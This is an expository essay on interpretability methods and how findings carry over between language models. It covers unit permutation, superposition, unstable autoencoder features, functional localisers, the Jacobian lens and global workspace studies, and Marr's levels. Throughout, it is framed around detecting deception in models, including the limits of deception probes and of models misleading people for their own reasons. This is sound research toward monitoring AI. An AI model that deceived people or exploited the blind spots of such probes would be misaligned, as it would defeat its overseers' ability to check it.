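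The brain regions that process language aren't in exactly the same place in everyone, so averaging activity across people at one coordinate can combine signals from different regions. Neuroscientists therefore often use a functional localiser, a short test to find the region separately in each person. For language, they might compare brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while the person reads lists of made-up words. They then study the region they found in the main experiment.

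### Two networks that differ only in numbering

Two networks can behave identically even though a finding about "unit 1" is true of only one of them. Take a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2.$$

Now swap the two units, along with the weights into and out of them:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad y = 3h_1 + 2h_2.$$

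The output is the same for every input. With the input (5, 1), the results are as follows.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | Output with unit 1 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Swapped | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Two networks can compute the same thing in the same way but have their units in a different order. Ablating unit 1 in both would then seem to show a failed replication. Training starts from random weights, so chance largely determines what each unit computes. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing what the network computes.

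Directions have this problem too. If we ignore the rescaling step, we could rotate every vector in a transformer's residual stream, adjust the weights that read and write those vectors, and get exactly the same outputs. The praise direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) would then become a different direction.

Networks share a few landmarks. Layers come in a fixed order, and models with the same vocabulary have the same input and output tokens. But a layer contains thousands of units, and models with different numbers of layers may perform the same function at different depths.

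### Shared units and unstable features

Even within one network, a concept may have no unit of its own if features share entries, which researchers call superposition. For example, three features can share two entries if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own direction and about −0.5 along the other two, so we can still identify it. Ablating just the first entry affects all three features. The first feature disappears, and the readings for the other two, when each is active, fall from 1 to 0.75.

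Researchers train sparse autoencoders to separate a network's activations into features. If every autoencoder found the same features, they could serve as a kind of anatomy. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. An older type of autoencoder was more consistent across seeds than the current standard type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

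Later work makes this less discouraging. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Each unstable feature mattered little, and most responded to rare surface details of the text.

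In a synthetic test, different seeds recovered the same small subspace but divided it up differently, so the unstable features weren't just noise. Suppose the activations vary within a plane. One autoencoder might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). No direction in the first pair closely matches one in the second, yet both pairs span the same plane. Researchers comparing two autoencoders should therefore compare the subspaces as well as the single features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good performance isn't enough to show that the features will recur.

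### The same place within one model

A probe locates a concept as a direction, a circuit analysis as a list of components, and an autoencoder as numbered features. To compare these findings, researchers have to translate one form into another. For a circuit, they can split the probe's score by component, as in the praise example. For an autoencoder, they can measure the angle between a feature's direction and the probe's. If the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the feature's is (1, 0), the cosine similarity is 0.6, and the feature accounts for 36% of the probe direction's squared length. Researchers still need an intervention to find out whether the shared part is what affects behaviour.

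Such interventions are much easier in a network than in a brain. Researchers can record every activation in a frozen model, rerun the same input exactly, and change one number at a time. They can also apply the probe, the ablation and the autoencoder to the same run, whereas neuroscientists usually have to combine a scan of one person with evidence from another person's stroke. He et al. also point out that a brain's response can differ between identical experiments, while researchers can control the randomness in a network. Within one frozen model, "unit 512 of layer 20" is therefore a more exact address than any brain coordinate, but it doesn't carry over to another model.

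### Aligning representations

Researchers can compare two models without a shared anatomy by checking whether they arrange the same texts in similar ways. In representational similarity analysis, researchers give both models the same inputs and, for each model, tabulate how similar its vectors are for every pair of inputs. The two tables will look alike if, for example, both models place "Paris" close to "Rome" and far from "seven". Renumbering the units or rotating the vectors doesn't change the tables.

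But two models can have similar tables overall and still differ on the concept of interest. If deception accounts for 1% of the variation in the activations, it will hardly affect the comparison. He and colleagues also cite work showing that vision models with the same behaviour can have different mechanisms.

Researchers can instead learn a map between the models. Suppose they find a matrix $N$ that predicts model A's vector for a text from model B's, so that $h_A \approx N h_B$. A probe direction $w_A$ from model A then becomes a direction in model B:

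$$w_A^\top h_A \approx w_A^\top N h_B = (N^\top w_A)^\top h_B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_B = N^\top w_A.$$

If B is a copy of A with its two entries swapped, the direction (0.6, 0.8) in A becomes (0.8, 0.6) in B, and the vector (3, 8) becomes (8, 3). The reading is 8.2 in both.

A good test would be to learn the map from ordinary texts, use it to translate a deception probe from model A to model B, and try the probe on deceptive answers from B without further training. Success would show that the two models have corresponding representations of whatever the probe detects. It wouldn't show that the probe detects deception, because a probe that actually detected obedience in A would translate into one that detects obedience in B.

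### Functional localisers in language models

A functional localiser needs no anatomical map, because researchers run the same test on each model to find the relevant units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes how Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. They used the kind of test that finds language areas in the human brain, and ablating the units it selected significantly impaired the models on language tasks.

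*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses a closely related method for grammar. It compares each unit's activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, ignoring whether the activations are positive or negative. For each unit it calculates

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $m$ is the average size of the activation, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of sentences in each set. If a unit averages 3 on one set and 2 on the other, with a standard deviation of 2 and 100 sentences in each, $t$ is about 3.5. The method keeps the 1% of units with the highest values, and as the title says, different types of agreement selected the same units.

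Keeping the top 1% of units always produces a "network", even in a model with no specialised units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) instead keeps only the units whose difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Its localisers target the ability to reason about what others believe and intend, which strategic deception also requires. The choice of unit also matters. The grammar study searched the entries of the residual stream, but a rotated copy of the model would behave the same and have different entries.

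Ablation doesn't fully settle whether a localiser has worked. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that AlKhamissi and colleagues may have found outlier neurons instead of a language network. Removing such neurons could harm a model's abilities in general, including its language. This is a reason to look for a double dissociation, in which removing a second set of units harms another ability, such as arithmetic, but leaves language intact. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* also ablates random units and the units least active during the task, as controls. If the least active units matter as much as the selected ones, strong activation is a poor guide to importance.

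A localiser also needs a contrast that isolates the concept. If the contrast is an instruction to lie, the localiser may in every model select units that track obedience rather than lying, and finding them in ten models would look like ten replications.

### Sharing an interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models solve a task in the same way, without first describing how either one solves it. They define an interpretation as a short algorithm that explains a model's decisions, and consider two interpretations equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

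The two methods for computing XOR show why this helps. Renumbering the units of a network that uses one method gives another implementation of the same algorithm, so it shouldn't count as a difference. A network that uses the other method counts as different, although comparing outputs alone would miss the difference. Sun and Toneva developed a procedure for estimating equivalence and tried it on transformers. They also proved conditions that link equivalence to the similarity of the models' representations.

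This is probably the most principled of the substitutes, because it compares algorithms directly. For deception, it is limited by the inputs researchers choose for the comparison. Two models that share an algorithm for following dishonest instructions would count as equivalent on inputs that contain such instructions, but they might still differ when they have a reason of their own to mislead someone.

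### Finding a workspace by its signs

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, to language models. According to the theory, most processes in the brain run separately, but a few contents at a time enter a shared workspace that makes them available to all the other processes. These are the contents a person can report and reason with. The theory assigns this sharing to neurons with long connections, concentrated in regions such as the prefrontal cortex, but a transformer has no such regions, so the paper uses the theory without its anatomy.

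Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic therefore listed five properties a workspace should have. Its contents should be reportable, respond to instructions, carry intermediate steps of reasoning, and be usable in many tasks, while routine processing should go on without them. The researchers searched for reportable representations and tested whether those had the other four properties.

Their search tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

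$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A large reading along the "spider" direction means that the model is disposed to output "spider" at some point, even if not immediately. Because each direction is labeled with a token, the vocabulary can partly replace a fixed anatomy when researchers compare models. They can look up "spider" in another model, which they can't do with a numbered unit.

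The main tests were interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped its internal representation of "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and made the same kind of swap from "Spanish" to "French". The model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

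Two methods can place the same concept in largely different directions within a single model. In one experiment, researchers built a direction for each unspoken intermediate concept, such as "China", by subtracting averages, as the simplest probes do. Only 10% to 15% of this direction's variance lay along a few of the lens directions. Yet swapping that part changed the model's answer to the expected one in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant lens readings fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. A probe can therefore identify a concept correctly even when most of its direction has little effect on the answer.

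Gurnee and colleagues looked for three structural signs. The lens readings were meaningful only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Capacity was limited to about six unrelated words from a list at once. Later MLP blocks amplified the lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which suggests broadcasting. The researchers acknowledge that their lens-based measures of the band might be artefacts, so they ran another test without the lens, feeding the model blends of two country names. Activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about the same 38% point they switched sharply to one country or the other.

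Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, accept many of these parallels in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) but list differences. The brain sustains its workspace with loops of activity, while a transformer's layers run in one direction. The theory also predicts dedicated neurons in the brain, whereas the model's workspace consists of directions in ordinary units that also carry other information. Gurnee and colleagues themselves don't claim to have found the whole architecture.

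The evidence that reasoning depends on the workspace while routine processing doesn't is mostly a single dissociation. Removing the strongest lens readings badly damaged multi-step reasoning and left simple classification almost intact, but this may partly be because multi-step reasoning is harder. The Spanish test is stronger because every question concerned the same language. However, the researchers changed the readings only at the words of the question, so the model may have used the unaltered passage to continue in Spanish. An intervention that damaged routine processing and spared flexible reasoning would complete the double dissociation.

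In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, another company's model. He reports that the core claims held up but the details replicated less well. The layers divided into four or five overlapping bands instead of three distinct blocks. The tests with rhyming poems and multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so those results may not show reasoning in steps. Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory but takes no firm position on whether it is a global workspace.

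Reading the workspace for signs of deception involves reverse inference. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", although the model's reply never mentioned them. These words suggest that the model had recognised a trick, but they might also appear when fraud is only the topic, so researchers would need to know how often that happens. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses.

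### Deception at three levels

He et al. propose organising such comparisons by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level the parts that carry them out. For example, two cash registers both add prices, but one might work in decimal with gears and the other in binary with silicon.

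For deception, the computational level would include a definition, tests across many conditions, and a theory that predicts when a given model will deceive. At the algorithmic level, researchers would look for representations that separate deceptive from honest answers, and ask whether one algorithm or several produce the deception. At the implementation level, they would trace the circuits that track the facts, the model's intention and what the user believes. He et al. say that interpretability has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

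The levels help show which comparisons make sense. Two models can share an algorithm without having matching parts, and both can deceive whenever lying would benefit them, even if their algorithms differ. But like the Research Domain Criteria in psychiatry, the framework has no rule for which level to trust when they conflict. He and colleagues admit that researchers can also draw the boundaries between levels differently. For example, some image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture. We could call texture part of the algorithm, or say that the system's real task is recognising textures. Similarly, one team could treat an instruction to lie as part of what defines the behaviour, and another as one of several causes.

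### Which inferences carry over

Within one frozen model, claims about units, directions and circuits all refer to exact locations, and any researcher with access to the model can check them. A double dissociation shows what each kind of damage does in that model, but it doesn't show that the model has separate modules.

Unit numbers carry over between checkpoints of the same model. Training changes the weights in small steps, so unit 512 in the later version developed from unit 512 in the earlier one, though what it represents may have changed. Researchers should apply the old probe unchanged and also train a new one. If only the new probe works, the information is still there but has moved. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of comparison between a base model and the finished assistant. They found that the workspace already existed in the base model, and that later training added the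 assistant's own reactions, such as safety concerns that appeared while the model was still reading the user's message.

| Finding | Later checkpoint of the same model | Separately trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 512 in layer 20 responds to lies | Same address, but test it again | No corresponding address |
| A direction separates lies from honest answers | Try the old direction first | Translate it with a map, or train a new probe |
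| Feature 9,041 of an autoencoder is active during lies | Run the same autoencoder and check that it still reconstructs the activations | Match features or subspaces, allowing for differences between seeds |
| Some head copies repeated names | Repeat the test | Repeat the test |
| The model stops lying when the listener knows the facts | Repeat the test | Repeat the test |

The last two findings carry over best to separately trained models because they don't specify a location in the network. Induction heads are the clearest success. Researchers can run the same tests on each new model and find the heads wherever they are, because the tests are specific to the mechanism. The tests for deception aren't yet that specific, so the same test may detect the same confound in two models.
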